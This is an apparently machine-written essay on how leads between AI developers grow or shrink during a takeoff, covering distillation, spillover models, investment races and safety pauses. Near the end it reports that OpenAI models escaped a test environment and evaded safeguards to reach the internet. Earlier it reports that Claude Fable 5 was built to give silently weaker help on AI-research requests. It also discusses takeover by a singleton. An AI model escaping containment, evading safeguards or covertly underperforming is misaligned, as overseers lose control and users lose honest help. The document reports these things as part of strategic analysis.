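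A laboratory also needs more than a good model to build a better one. Epoch points out that reasoning across many kinds of task typically requires large-scale training by trial and error, so a follower that distils still has to build the practice environments and do that training itself. In the research equation, copying a model raises the follower's S once, and later growth depends on the follower's own research input and how well it turns that input into progress.

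### Catching up with less compute

Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model has already reached. It differs from frontier progress, which is the rise, due to better algorithms, in the highest capability anyone can reach with a given amount of compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, estimates catch-up progress at 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. An earlier estimate of threefold a year covered only the first stage of training.

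For a given score on a general index of AI capability, the method picks out each model that reached that score with less training compute than any before it, then fits a line through these models to find how fast the required compute falls each year. Across a range of scores, the median fall is 16-fold a year and the weighted average (on a logarithmic scale) is about 60-fold. The author expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

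That interval is wide because the rates for individual scores run from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that the result came from two models known for using compute wastefully, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The author removed both and still got a median of 16 and an average of 44, and the critic withdrew the objection. The critic still thought the method overestimated catch-up, partly because newer models are trained more for the tests, but agreed that threefold was too low. For one score, the critic predicted about a 13-fold fall in the following year.

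Suppose a follower can train with a tenth of the compute that the leader used. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 20-fold a year, the follower matches the leader's current model in about nine months. At 60-fold a year it needs about seven months, and at threefold more than two years. The faster rates fit the measured lags far better, although followers' compute also grows, which shortens the wait.

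A modeller shouldn't use 20-fold a year as the growth rate of S for the leader. At that rate S would double every 2.8 months, compared with the 4.5 months that Chan and colleagues use, and distillation probably accounts for part of the difference. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation into small models also explains most of the fall in the cost of running AI. A leader can't distil a model that nobody has built yet, so only followers can make this part of catch-up progress.

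### Faster research and a smaller reward

Spillover speeds up the field because developers don't have to repeat each other's work. Suppose five laboratories each produce one unit of results a year, and 40% of any rival's results repeat one's own. With no spillover, each laboratory advances by one unit a year. If half of the rivals' results arrive in time, each advances by 2.2 units, and if all do, by 3.4. These illustrative figures assume that no two rivals send the same result. As with duplication, a forecast fitted to past progress should change only if the level of spillover differs from past levels.

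Spillover also lowers the reward for leading. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a leader whose rivals are ten months behind gets 4.7 times as much from each chip as they do. If results reach the rivals sooner and the lag falls to four months, the leader gets only 1.9 times as much. The leader pays for all the research in both cases. Epoch considers research costs the main reason AI companies are not yet profitable, so a follower that could avoid them would save a lot of money.

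In practice followers avoid only some of these costs. MiniMax and Zhipu, which makes GLM, still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Economic research on other industries also suggests that spillovers are real but limited. In one estimate that Epoch cites, a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Epoch doubts that effects of this size could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

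### How automation could close the channels

Leaders have started to restrict distillation, the channel that probably helps followers most. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that new safeguards had cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Anonymous sources claim that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose defences they considered looser. Nobody has confirmed this publicly, but it is plausible because a follower needs only one good model to distil. Spillover through this channel therefore depends on the least protected leading model.

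A developer can also sell a model while withholding its ability to do AI research. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the documentation that the model would recognise requests about developing leading language models and give less effective help without telling the user. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and made the restriction visible, and that another model, Opus 4.8, now answers the requests that Anthropic's filters flag. A rival can therefore buy Fable 5's help with most work but not its full help in building a competitor. If AI does most research during takeoff, the ability to do AI research matters most, and benchmark scores would not reveal that followers lacked it.

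Some systems never reach customers. Epoch's data for May 2026 list an "AI co-mathematician" from DeepMind as unreleased, with no score on the index. Lags measured from released models leave out such systems. If a leader's best internal model were three months ahead of its best product, a follower four months behind that product would be seven months behind the internal model.

Employees who moved to a rival would probably also bring less knowledge with them. Today a laboratory's knowledge is spread over hundreds or thousands of people, any of whom can resign. If AI systems ran most experiments, each person would know a smaller part of what the laboratory had found, and the AI systems couldn't leave for a rival. But the remaining human staff would still know which broad approaches had worked, and that alone can save a rival months. Stealing the model weights would become more valuable, because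 the thief would get the AI systems that did most of the research.

Some discoveries are of little use without a lot of compute. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's gains in training efficiency to innovations that help more at larger scale. Innovations that help equally at every scale improved efficiency less than tenfold in total. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* finds that the largest advances also needed a lot of compute to develop and test. A small follower can skip some of that testing if it knows the leader's result, but it still gains less than the leader from the same idea. The need for compute would also slow the leader in a software-only takeoff.

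Automation could also help followers. The academics who built RoseTTAFold needed months to turn an outline into a working system, and a follower with thousands of automated researchers could try many more reconstructions at once. How much this helps depends on whether the hard part is thinking of the missing details or having the chips to test them.

Leaders have a reason to keep their results secret even though secrecy slows the field, because they have less to learn from followers than followers have to learn from them. Suppose a leader and a follower produce equal amounts of research, and half of each one's results reach the other. If 80% of the follower's work repeats the leader's but only 20% of the leader's repeats the follower's, ending all exchange slows the leader by 9% and the follower by 29%. If the two were at the same level and 40% of each one's work repeated the other's, ending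 exchange would slow each by 23%.

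## Whether a lead grows or shrinks during takeoff

An aggregate model has only one developer, so it can't show who ends up ahead. The smallest model that can show this has two developers, a leader and a follower, each with its own compute share and software. Each also learns from the other's research, and the useful inflow, θ, measures how much.

### A leader and a follower

In the two-developer model, each side's software improves through its own research and through what it picks up from the other side:

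leader's growth rate = leader's research + θ_L × follower's research

follower's growth rate = follower's research + θ_F × leader's research

Each side's research follows the law for automated research, δ × (s × C)^λ × S^(λ−β), with its own s and S. The follower usually has the larger θ because it has more to learn. In the earlier example, where a leader and a follower exchange half their results, θ_L was 0.1 and θ_F was 0.4.

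The lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. To find out whether it is changing, one compares the follower's speed today with the leader's speed when the leader had equally good software:

change in lag per month = 1 − (follower's speed now ÷ leader's speed at the same level)

The follower's lag stays constant if it advances as fast as the leader did at the same level of software, grows if it advances more slowly and shrinks if it advances faster. If nothing passes between the two developers and the stock of chips is fixed, only compute makes these speeds differ, because both developers face equally hard problems at the same level. When λ is 0.5, a follower with half the leader's compute advances at 0.71 times the leader's speed and falls another 0.29 months behind every month.

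The table shows where a follower that starts four months behind would be after a year. The calculations are illustrative and assume λ = 0.5 and a fixed stock of chips. The last column also assumes r = 1, so neither side speeds up or slows down.

| Follower's compute, relative to the leader's | Lag after a year, no exchange | Lag after a year, θ_L = 0.1 and θ_F = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4.0 months | 0.7 months |
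| Half | 7.5 months | 3.6 months |
| A quarter | 10.0 months | 5.7 months |
| A tenth | 12.2 months | 7.7 months |

With this much exchange, a follower needs about 44% of the leader's compute to keep its lag constant. The 0.7 months in the top row is probably too low, since a follower that has nearly caught up has less left to learn from the leader.

A growing supply of chips also helps the follower, because the follower reaches each level of software later, when chips are more plentiful. If the world's stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year and each developer's share stays constant, a follower with 67% of the leader's compute can stay four months behind without any exchange. Anthropic had about that fraction of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. In a software-only takeoff, the chip supply would not grow, and the same follower would start to fall further behind.

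### The same lag can mean a larger advantage

The leader's advantage in capability, S_L divided by S_F, can grow while the lag stays the same. Suppose two developers have equal compute and exchange nothing, so the follower repeats the leader's path four months later. If r is above 1, the ratio grows because the leader is further along an accelerating path. If r is 1, the ratio stays constant, and if r is below 1, it shrinks. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, compares the accelerating case to identical cars speeding up on a motorway ramp. The distance between them grows, but the second car passes each point the same number of seconds after the first.

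If the lag stays at four months, the leader's advantage is the cube root of the yearly growth factor. The table gives illustrative values. The last column assumes the leader has 11% of the world's AI chips and every other chip runs software four months old.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Leader's advantage at a 4-month lag | Lag that would keep the advantage at 1.4 | Leader's share of the world's effective compute |
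|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.4 times | 4 months | 15% |
| 30-fold | 3.1 times | 39 days | 28% |
| 1,000-fold | 10 times | 19 days | 55% |

So a company with a ninth of the world's chips could end up with more than half of the world's effective compute while its lead over its rivals stayed at four months. To prevent this, the rivals would have to cut their lag to less than three weeks.

At threefold annual growth, the lag of three to nine months in *AI 2027* gives the leader an advantage of 1.3 to 2.3 times. At thousandfold annual growth, the same lag gives an advantage of 5.6 to 178 times, so readers can infer little about the balance of power from a lag without knowing the growth rate.

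### Local or broad takeoff

In 2008, the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether takeoff would be local to one project or spread across much of the economy.

Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff, in which a project that was slightly ahead might leave the rest of the world behind within weeks or less. He reasoned that an AI improving its own design could use each gain to find the next, and that a small change in design might make a large difference to ability, as he thought had happened between chimpanzee and human brains. He also doubted that projects could easily swap parts between differently built AIs.

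Hanson expected a broad takeoff. He thought a mind gets most of its power from a large stock of useful knowledge and tools, which many groups build and trade with each other. A project that tried to make everything itself would fall behind those that bought from others. Farming and industry both greatly sped up economic growth, but no single village or factory outgrew the rest of the world.

In the two-developer model, Yudkowsky's view corresponds to an r well above 1 and a θ_F near 0. Hanson's corresponds to a high θ_F, with each project doing only a small part of all research. So far, the evidence on how easily results transfer supports Hanson, because the leading language models share the same basic design and followers learn a lot from papers, former employees and the models' own answers. The evidence on the number of participants supports him less, because only a few companies can afford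 to train a leading model. Nobody has measured r or θ for a laboratory where AI does nearly all the research, which is the case Yudkowsky had in mind.

In Ben Hoffman's *Paths to singleton*, projects choose how much to exchange. If it is most profitable to sell each advance as soon as it is ready, anyone with money can assemble a leading AI and the field moves forward together. If projects instead keep their advances to improve their own AI, a follower can't buy what it lacks. At some point the leading project might stop maximizing its earnings and put all its AI's work into self-improvement. Hoffman thinks this could give it enough of a lead to become a "singleton", a single agent that controls everything.

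Hoffman also explains why secrecy may not protect a lead. Rivals that know a method works may rediscover it faster than the leader can find the next one. The leader may also make the most money by renting out its AI, which lets a rich rival use it to build a competitor. Further improvements may not be profitable until the economy has grown, which gives rivals time to catch up.

Today's leading developers mostly sell access to their AI and keep their methods secret. Such access helps rivals less than Hoffman's argument suggests if the developer can withhold the ability that matters most, as Anthropic tried to do when it limited how much Claude Fable 5 would help with AI research.

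A project that stops trading gives up the income it uses to buy chips. Suppose an AI's quality depends equally on chips, which the project can only buy with its earnings, and on software, which it can only improve through its own research. If each grows in proportion to the work spent on it, the AI improves fastest when the project divides its work evenly between earning and research. A leader that withdrew from trade would therefore slow its own progress in the long run.

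In a takeoff that lasts only months, however, money buys few new chips in time, so dropping customers to free up compute for research makes more sense. If the leader doubled its research compute this way and the follower kept serving its own customers, the lag would change as much as if the follower's compute were halved.

### How large a lead is decisive

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough to allow "complete world domination". An actor can have such an advantage and never use it. Bostrom thought a single project was most likely to gain it in a fast takeoff, but Kokotajlo argued in August 2019 that a slow takeoff could produce it too.

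Kokotajlo described a slow or "soft" takeoff as something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He thought a 30-year technological lead was probably enough for dominance during the Industrial Revolution, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough in a soft takeoff. Leads of that length are fairly common. A leader might also keep its lead by hoarding ideas, attracting the best staff and lobbying for rules that hold back its competitors. Spies in a takeoff would have a few years to steal from a single company, rather than the decades they had to steal from a whole economy during the Industrial Revolution.

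Kokotajlo later retracted an important part of this argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a field finds 100 ideas a year and the leader is three years ahead, with 300 ideas that nobody else has. If everyone works ten times faster, those 300 ideas amount to a lead of only 3.6 months. By Kokotajlo's own rule, a decisive lead at that speed is three years, or 3,000 ideas.

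Whether the leader can build the lead it needs depends on how much of the field's progress it makes itself. In Kokotajlo's example, the leader finds 10% of new ideas, and the other 90% are public and help the leader and the follower equally. A leader that shares nothing would gain 100 ideas a year on a follower that gets all the public ones, and would need 27 years to extend its lead to 3,000 ideas. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one would have been in the 20th century.

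He still believes that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. With the same numbers, such a company would need nine years if progress ran ten times faster, but about 11 months if it ran a hundred times faster. His claim is therefore plausible at the fast end of his range but not at the slow end.

A company also might not be able to dominate at all, since governments have armies. Kokotajlo reports that Paul Christiano, who has also written about takeoff, agreed that a major nation might gain a decisive advantage but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small groups have often taken control of large ones. He imagines a company using AI to help it capture its government through lobbying and activism rather than by fighting it.

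### Leads that grow through the economy

A lead can also grow through deployment and income. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models a leading and a following economic bloc and tracks the gaps between them in technology, deployment and hardware. Sytsma calls an advantage decisive if these gaps keep widening on their own until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

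The case is clearest when hardware is plentiful. Diffusion closes the technology gap at some yearly rate, and the deployment gap closes at another. But the leader learns how to improve its AI from wider deployment, and better AI leads to wider deployment, so each gap widens the other. If technology doesn't also reinforce itself, the gaps grow when the product of the two reinforcing rates exceeds the product of the two closing rates.

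Suppose the technology gap closes at a rate of 0.14, enough to halve it in about five years, and the deployment gap closes at 0.2. The product of these two rates is 0.028. If the two reinforcing rates are 0.2 each, their product is 0.04, which is larger than 0.028, so the lead grows. If they are 0.1 each, their product is only 0.01, so the lead shrinks. This combination of rates is illustrative, but each rate lies within Sytsma's ranges. A lead can therefore become permanent even if AI doesn't improve itself and knowledge spreads to the follower.

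A hardware shortage slows the growth of the deployment gap, but it can also protect the leader if the leader can use its higher income to buy new capacity faster than the follower can build it.

Sytsma also lets the technology gap feed its own growth, at up to 0.5 a year, to represent AI that improves itself. This figure is based on recent estimates of software progress, a fourfold speed-up from automation, and an assumption that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after rivals have copied what they can. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the figure would be about 0.2. So this model also relies on a guess about spillover, which largely determines how strong the self-reinforcing effect can be.

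Sytsma acknowledges that the strengths of the learning and deployment effects have no empirical precedent, and explores wide ranges for them. Some combinations lead to convergence and others to extreme dominance. The equations also allow a gap to grow without limit, but if catching up gets easier as the gap widens, the gap would settle at a large but finite size.

How much a software-only takeoff would concentrate power depends on how far ahead the leader gets. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves by about three factors of ten and then slows down. If those gains came evenly over a year, a follower four months behind would have software up to ten times worse than the leader's, and would catch up four months after the leader stopped improving. In a faster scenario, software improves by six factors of ten or more over several months. If six factors of ten came evenly over six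 months, the same follower's software would be up to 10,000 times worse.

In both cases the follower eventually catches up unless the leader uses its months-long lead to gain a lasting advantage, such as by buying up chips or getting the government to restrict its rivals. Forethought also expects that in the rapid scenario better technology would shorten the delays in designing and making chips. Chip-driven growth would then start before software progress slowed, and the follower might never get the chance to catch up.

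*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* counts a takeover by whoever controls superintelligent AI among the main dangers of an intelligence explosion. It recommends ensuring in advance that many parties, within and across countries, keep access to the most advanced AI. In the two-developer model, this access would raise θ_F if it included help with AI research.

### Who has led since 2023

By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and 16 more models had taken the lead by June 2026. These 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days.

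The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times. It suggests that GPT-4 was unusually far ahead and that competition has since become much fiercer. But many of the 17 models replaced a model from the same company, so the leading company changed only about eight to ten times.

Epoch's dates and scores imply that OpenAI led without a break for 194 days from September 2024, first with o1-mini and then with o1. It led for at least another 161 days in 2025, with o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. In total, it led for at least three-quarters of the time between September 2024 and June 2026. Anthropic and Google were the only other companies to lead.

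Many of these leads were also tiny. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is well within the margin of error. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 points to 161.0, and each score's uncertainty range was more than ten points wide. Epoch says several of the leads would have lasted moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

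The order has kept changing since June. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second on its own index. Meta, which had never led Epoch's index, ranked third among companies. All these changes have been among American companies. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven.

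This record only partly supports Kokotajlo's 2019 argument. GPT-4 is the only single model whose lead reached his minimum of 0.3 years, though o1 came close. OpenAI's longer runs at the top also reached it, but a run can last longer than rivals' lag, because a rival may have passed OpenAI's older models while newer ones kept the company in front.

Frequent changes in which company leads are not evidence that followers are catching up. If two equally good laboratories each released a model every 14 weeks and took turns, the lead would change every seven weeks even though neither was gaining on the other. But the leading companies have stayed close together, which makes it unlikely that any of them would enter takeoff with a lead of several years.

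### Why automation could end the turnover

While humans do the research, better software slows a leader's progress because the remaining problems are harder. Once AI does the research, better software also gives the leader a larger workforce. In the earlier worked case (λ = 0.5, β = 0.4), with equal resources and no exchange, a leader with twice the follower's software efficiency improves 24% more slowly than the follower before automation and 7% faster after it. The leader's advantage in capability therefore shrinks before automation and grows after it, even though the companies, their chips and the lag between them are the same.

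The switch to automated research could also turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose software efficiency has been doubling every 4.5 months and the follower is seven weeks behind, so the leader's software is 1.3 times as efficient. The leader then automates its research and works ten times faster. If the follower automates seven weeks later, the leader will by then have made what would have been 70 weeks of progress at the old pace, and its software will be 12 times as efficient as the follower's.

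If the leader's new results instead reach the follower immediately, and θ_F is 0.4, the follower would move at five times its old pace, with four-fifths of its progress coming from the leader's research. It would automate its research after about ten days, when the leader was only 1.6 times ahead. (Both calculations are illustrative and leave out what the leader learns from the follower.) So in those few weeks, the flow of results between the two matters more than how close they were at the start.

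Most of the ways research results spread depend on people and may not speed up along with the research. An employee who changes companies still has to resign, move and settle in, and people still have to decide when to publish a paper. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more generally that human decisions and institutions fall behind when technology speeds up. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review applied this to leads, arguing that if leaks and spying continue at their old speed while research accelerates, a company can hoard more and more ideas. Kokotajlo agreed that this makes a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier periods of rapid growth, but he was unsure whether this effect outweighs the shrinking of leads in clock time.

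Even very fast copying might leave a noticeable gap. Suppose a follower always got the leader's results two weeks late, the time Anthropic reportedly took to reproduce OpenAI's reasoning method. If the leader worked ten times faster than today, the follower would be behind by 20 weeks of progress at the current pace, enough to double software efficiency.

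## How rivalry changes the amount invested

Each developer considers its rivals when deciding how much to spend, but takeoff models leave this out. *GATE*'s planner has no competitors, and Davidson sets the path of investment by hand, without modeling profit incentives. When readers of his report asked about this omission, he called it "a significant weakness" and said that AI companies might struggle to capture the value they create. If so, they might be unable to pay for training runs much above $5 billion, which would slow takeoff.

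Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether competition makes firms spend more on innovation or less. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what a firm expects to happen if it does nothing.

### What an established firm has to lose

In 1962 Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist has a weak reason to innovate. Suppose it earns $60 billion from its existing product, and a new product would raise that to $100 billion. The monopolist gains only $40 billion, because the new product replaces the old one. An outsider that earns nothing today would gain the full $100 billion if it captured the whole market, so it would pay up to two and a half times as much for the same invention. Economists call this the replacement effect.

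Arrow's monopolist compares innovating with carrying on as before. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that a monopolist often can't carry on as before, because a rival will innovate if the monopolist doesn't. Suppose the rival's entry would leave each firm with $30 billion. The monopolist then gains $70 billion by innovating first, while the rival gains $30 billion, so the monopolist will outbid the rival. This result assumes that two competing firms earn less in total than one monopolist, and that the higher bidder is certain to get the invention. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that Arrow's effect can return when success is uncertain, because the established firm keeps earning from its old product until one firm succeeds, and so has less reason to hurry.

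Google is in the position these theories describe. Its managers have acknowledged that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot don't yet bring in as much advertising income as ordinary search links, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. Without rivals, Google would have a good reason to introduce AI slowly. But it is spending about $200 billion on capital projects this year, which suggests that it fears losing users more than losing income from links. Much of that money builds data centres for cloud customers, though, so Google is spending less than the full amount to defend search.

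### A race with numbers

Glenn Loury (1979) and Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) modelled races in which spending more makes early success more likely but does not guarantee it. The example here follows Lee and Wilde. Identical laboratories compete for a prize worth $100 billion, which goes entirely to the first to finish. Each pays a yearly cost until somebody wins.

A laboratory that spends x billion dollars a year succeeds at a yearly rate of h = 0.1 × √x. At $25 billion a year, h is 0.5, so a laboratory working alone would need two years on average. The square root corresponds to a λ of 0.5. Write H for the sum of all the laboratories' rates, and let the interest rate be 10%. Then, in billions of dollars:

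expected profit of one laboratory = (100 × h − x) ÷ (0.1 + H)

The numerator is what the laboratory expects to win in each year of the race, minus what it spends that year. The denominator is larger when the race ends sooner or when future money counts for less. Each laboratory chooses the x that maximizes its profit, given what the others spend.

| Laboratories | Spending per laboratory, per year | Total spending, per year | Average time until someone wins | Expected profit per laboratory |
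|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.4 billion | $5.4 billion | 52 months | $54 billion |
| 2 | $12.9 billion | $26 billion | 17 months | $28 billion |
| 3 | $16.7 billion | $50 billion | 10 months | $18 billion |
| 5 | $20.0 billion | $100 billion | 5 months | $11 billion |

Each new rival makes the others spend more, because a laboratory that delays may lose the prize instead of just getting it later. In Loury's version, where laboratories commit their whole cost at the start, each laboratory spends less as rivals join, although the first success still comes sooner.

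The rivals also spend more than would maximize their combined profit. A single owner of the same five laboratories would spend $7.5 billion a year in total, take about 20 months, and expect a profit of $75 billion, compared with $53 billion for the five rivals combined. So a takeoff model that lets a single profit-seeking owner choose the spending could greatly underestimate the speed of progress. The difference is this large because the winner takes the whole prize and laboratories can buy as much research as they like, whereas real developers run short of chips and cash long before they can spend 13 times as much.

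### When rivals discourage investment

Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in 2005 that innovation among British firms first rose with competition and then fell, an inverted U. They attribute this to two opposing effects. Where firms are technologically level, tougher competition lowers what they earn by staying level, so each has more to gain by pulling ahead. Where one firm already leads, tougher competition lowers what a laggard would earn by catching up, so the laggard tries less. The first effect dominates when competition is weak, because level firms have little reason to pull ahead and most industries stay level. As competition intensifies, firms don't stay level for long, so discouraged laggards become common and innovation falls.

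The pattern does not hold everywhere. Aamir Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation in American data. If the mechanism applies to AI, rivalry should raise spending at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models are similarly capable, and could lower it at a developer well behind them.

Spillovers also discourage investment, because a developer doesn't get paid for what its rivals learn from it. Charles Jones and John Williams estimated in 1998 that the best level of research spending for the United States was at least two to four times the actual level. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen (2013) measured separately how much a company gains from research by firms with similar technology and how much it loses when research by firms selling similar products draws away its customers. The gains were larger on average. They estimated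 that research returned about 55% to society and 21% to the firm that paid for it.

In the worked race, copying would reduce the winner's prize. If it cut the prize in half, the five laboratories would spend about $25 billion a year instead of $100 billion, and the race would take twice as long. Averages across American industry can't show which effect is larger in AI, where the prize may be far bigger and followers can copy within months.

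### The spending of 2026

Four companies build most of the data centres that leading developers use. The table, based on Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), shows their October plans for capital spending in 2026 and how much those plans had changed during the year. For Microsoft, the baseline for the change since January is Fitzgerald's own estimate of more than $140 billion.

| Company | Plan in October | Change since July | Change since January |
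|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | None | Up $20 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion | None | Up $20 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | Low end up $5 billion | Up $10–20 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | Down $5 billion | Up by at most $30 billion |

In the third quarter, the four spent 84% more than a year earlier. Their capital spending over the first nine months was $497 billion, nearly equal to the $498 billion in cash their businesses generated, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). In the same months of 2025, they had $144 billion left over. Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares, on which they spent more than $66 billion in that period of 2025.

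Executives have given both kinds of reason. Sundar Pichai, who runs Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was far greater than that of investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being late to superintelligence would be worse for Meta. Amazon's Andy Jassy has instead stressed that the company sells new AI capacity as fast as it can install it. None of these statements is strong evidence, because executives asking shareholders to accept lower profits will naturally mention whichever reason shareholders find convincing, and shareholders worry about both. The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) describes investors who fear both that companies are overspending and that they will fall behind by spending too little.

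### Rivalry or expected demand

High spending doesn't show that companies are racing. In the worked example, a laboratory with no rivals that expected a prize of $200 billion would spend $12.8 billion a year, almost exactly as much as each of two rivals competing for a $100 billion prize.

A better test is how a company reacts when a rival changes course. If a rival stops, a company that was mainly racing can invest less, while one that was mainly serving demand would want more chips because some of the rival's customers will come to it. OpenAI's training pauses in August and September 2026 are a rough version of this test. The four companies' plans hardly changed between July and October, and Microsoft's cut reflected late deliveries of capacity from other firms. But the pauses were short and companies order data centres long in advance, so plans would probably have changed little under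 either explanation.

Full data centres suggest that companies are investing to meet demand, since a company that had bought chips only to match its rivals would have some to spare. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of compute, as Siddiqui reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Cloud sales are harder to interpret. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, but Anthropic is one of its customers and may be buying compute to keep up with OpenAI.

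Rivalry better explains why the companies are spending so quickly. Chips improve every year, so a company without competitors could save money by spreading out its purchases. According to Finance.ua, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta instead spent about $45 billion more than they took in during the third quarter, compared with a surplus of $36 billion a year earlier. But unserved customers are also a reason to hurry, and both motives probably contribute. Nobody has measured how much of the $720–740 billion planned for 2026 the companies would have spent without rivals.

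### Common suppliers and investors

In a takeoff model, the effect of extra spending depends on how much extra compute it buys. Suppose rivalry doubles what developers spend on chips. If chip factories can't produce any more, prices double and research goes no faster. If supply rises by half, research speeds up by a factor of 1.22 at λ = 0.5. Either way, much of the additional money goes to suppliers through higher prices. The patent-race models therefore apply less well here, because they assume each laboratory can buy more research without raising the price for the others.

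The suppliers also finance the race. Finance.ua reports that Meta has announced plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. In November 2025, Nvidia and Microsoft, which already held stakes in OpenAI, announced that they would invest in Anthropic, with up to $10 billion from Nvidia and up to $5 billion from Microsoft. Anthropic agreed at the same time to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

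An investor with stakes in two laboratories gains little when one takes customers from the other, so shared ownership could soften competition. A chip supplier has the opposite interest, because it sells more when the laboratories try to outspend each other. Nvidia is both, but its chip sales are so much larger than its stakes that it probably gains more when competition is intense. The laboratories also depend on a few companies, so the race could end suddenly. If Nvidia or the large cloud companies ran into financial trouble, several developers would have to cut spending at the same time. A model that treats the firms as independent would leave out this risk.

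### Racing by cutting precautions

Developers can also compete on speed by taking fewer precautions. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of ability minus s builds the first powerful AI, and it avoids disaster with probability s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

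Suppose two teams know each other's ability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by choosing just under s − Δ, and this is also what winning is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The follower therefore overtakes if s is above Δ/e, and the leader's best choice is as much safety as it can afford without losing:

leader's safety level = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

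With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity reduces it to 40%. If neither team has a lead, the winner takes no precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger can increase when there are more teams or when teams know more about each other's progress, since a team that knows exactly how close its rivals are knows how much safety it has to give up to compete. The model has no regulators or binding agreements, and each team chooses only once, so its percentages aren't predictions. Its more useful result is that only a company with a lead can give up some speed for safety.

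Anthropic's policy has moved towards this logic. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It did have such a lead around that time. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

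### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice without any promise from its rivals to do the same. In August it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the pause in the final stage of training models for release lasted two weeks. In September the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that this came "at a real competitive cost".

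These pauses don't fit the simplest version of a race, in which no company ever stops alone. Companies pause partly because an accident also hurts the company that causes it, and partly because a short pause still loses them little ground. To illustrate, if software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a laboratory that halts all research for two weeks falls about 7% behind a rival that keeps going. If efficiency grew a thousandfold a year, the same pause would put it about 23% behind. So companies' willingness to pause in 2026 is weak evidence that they would do so during takeoff.

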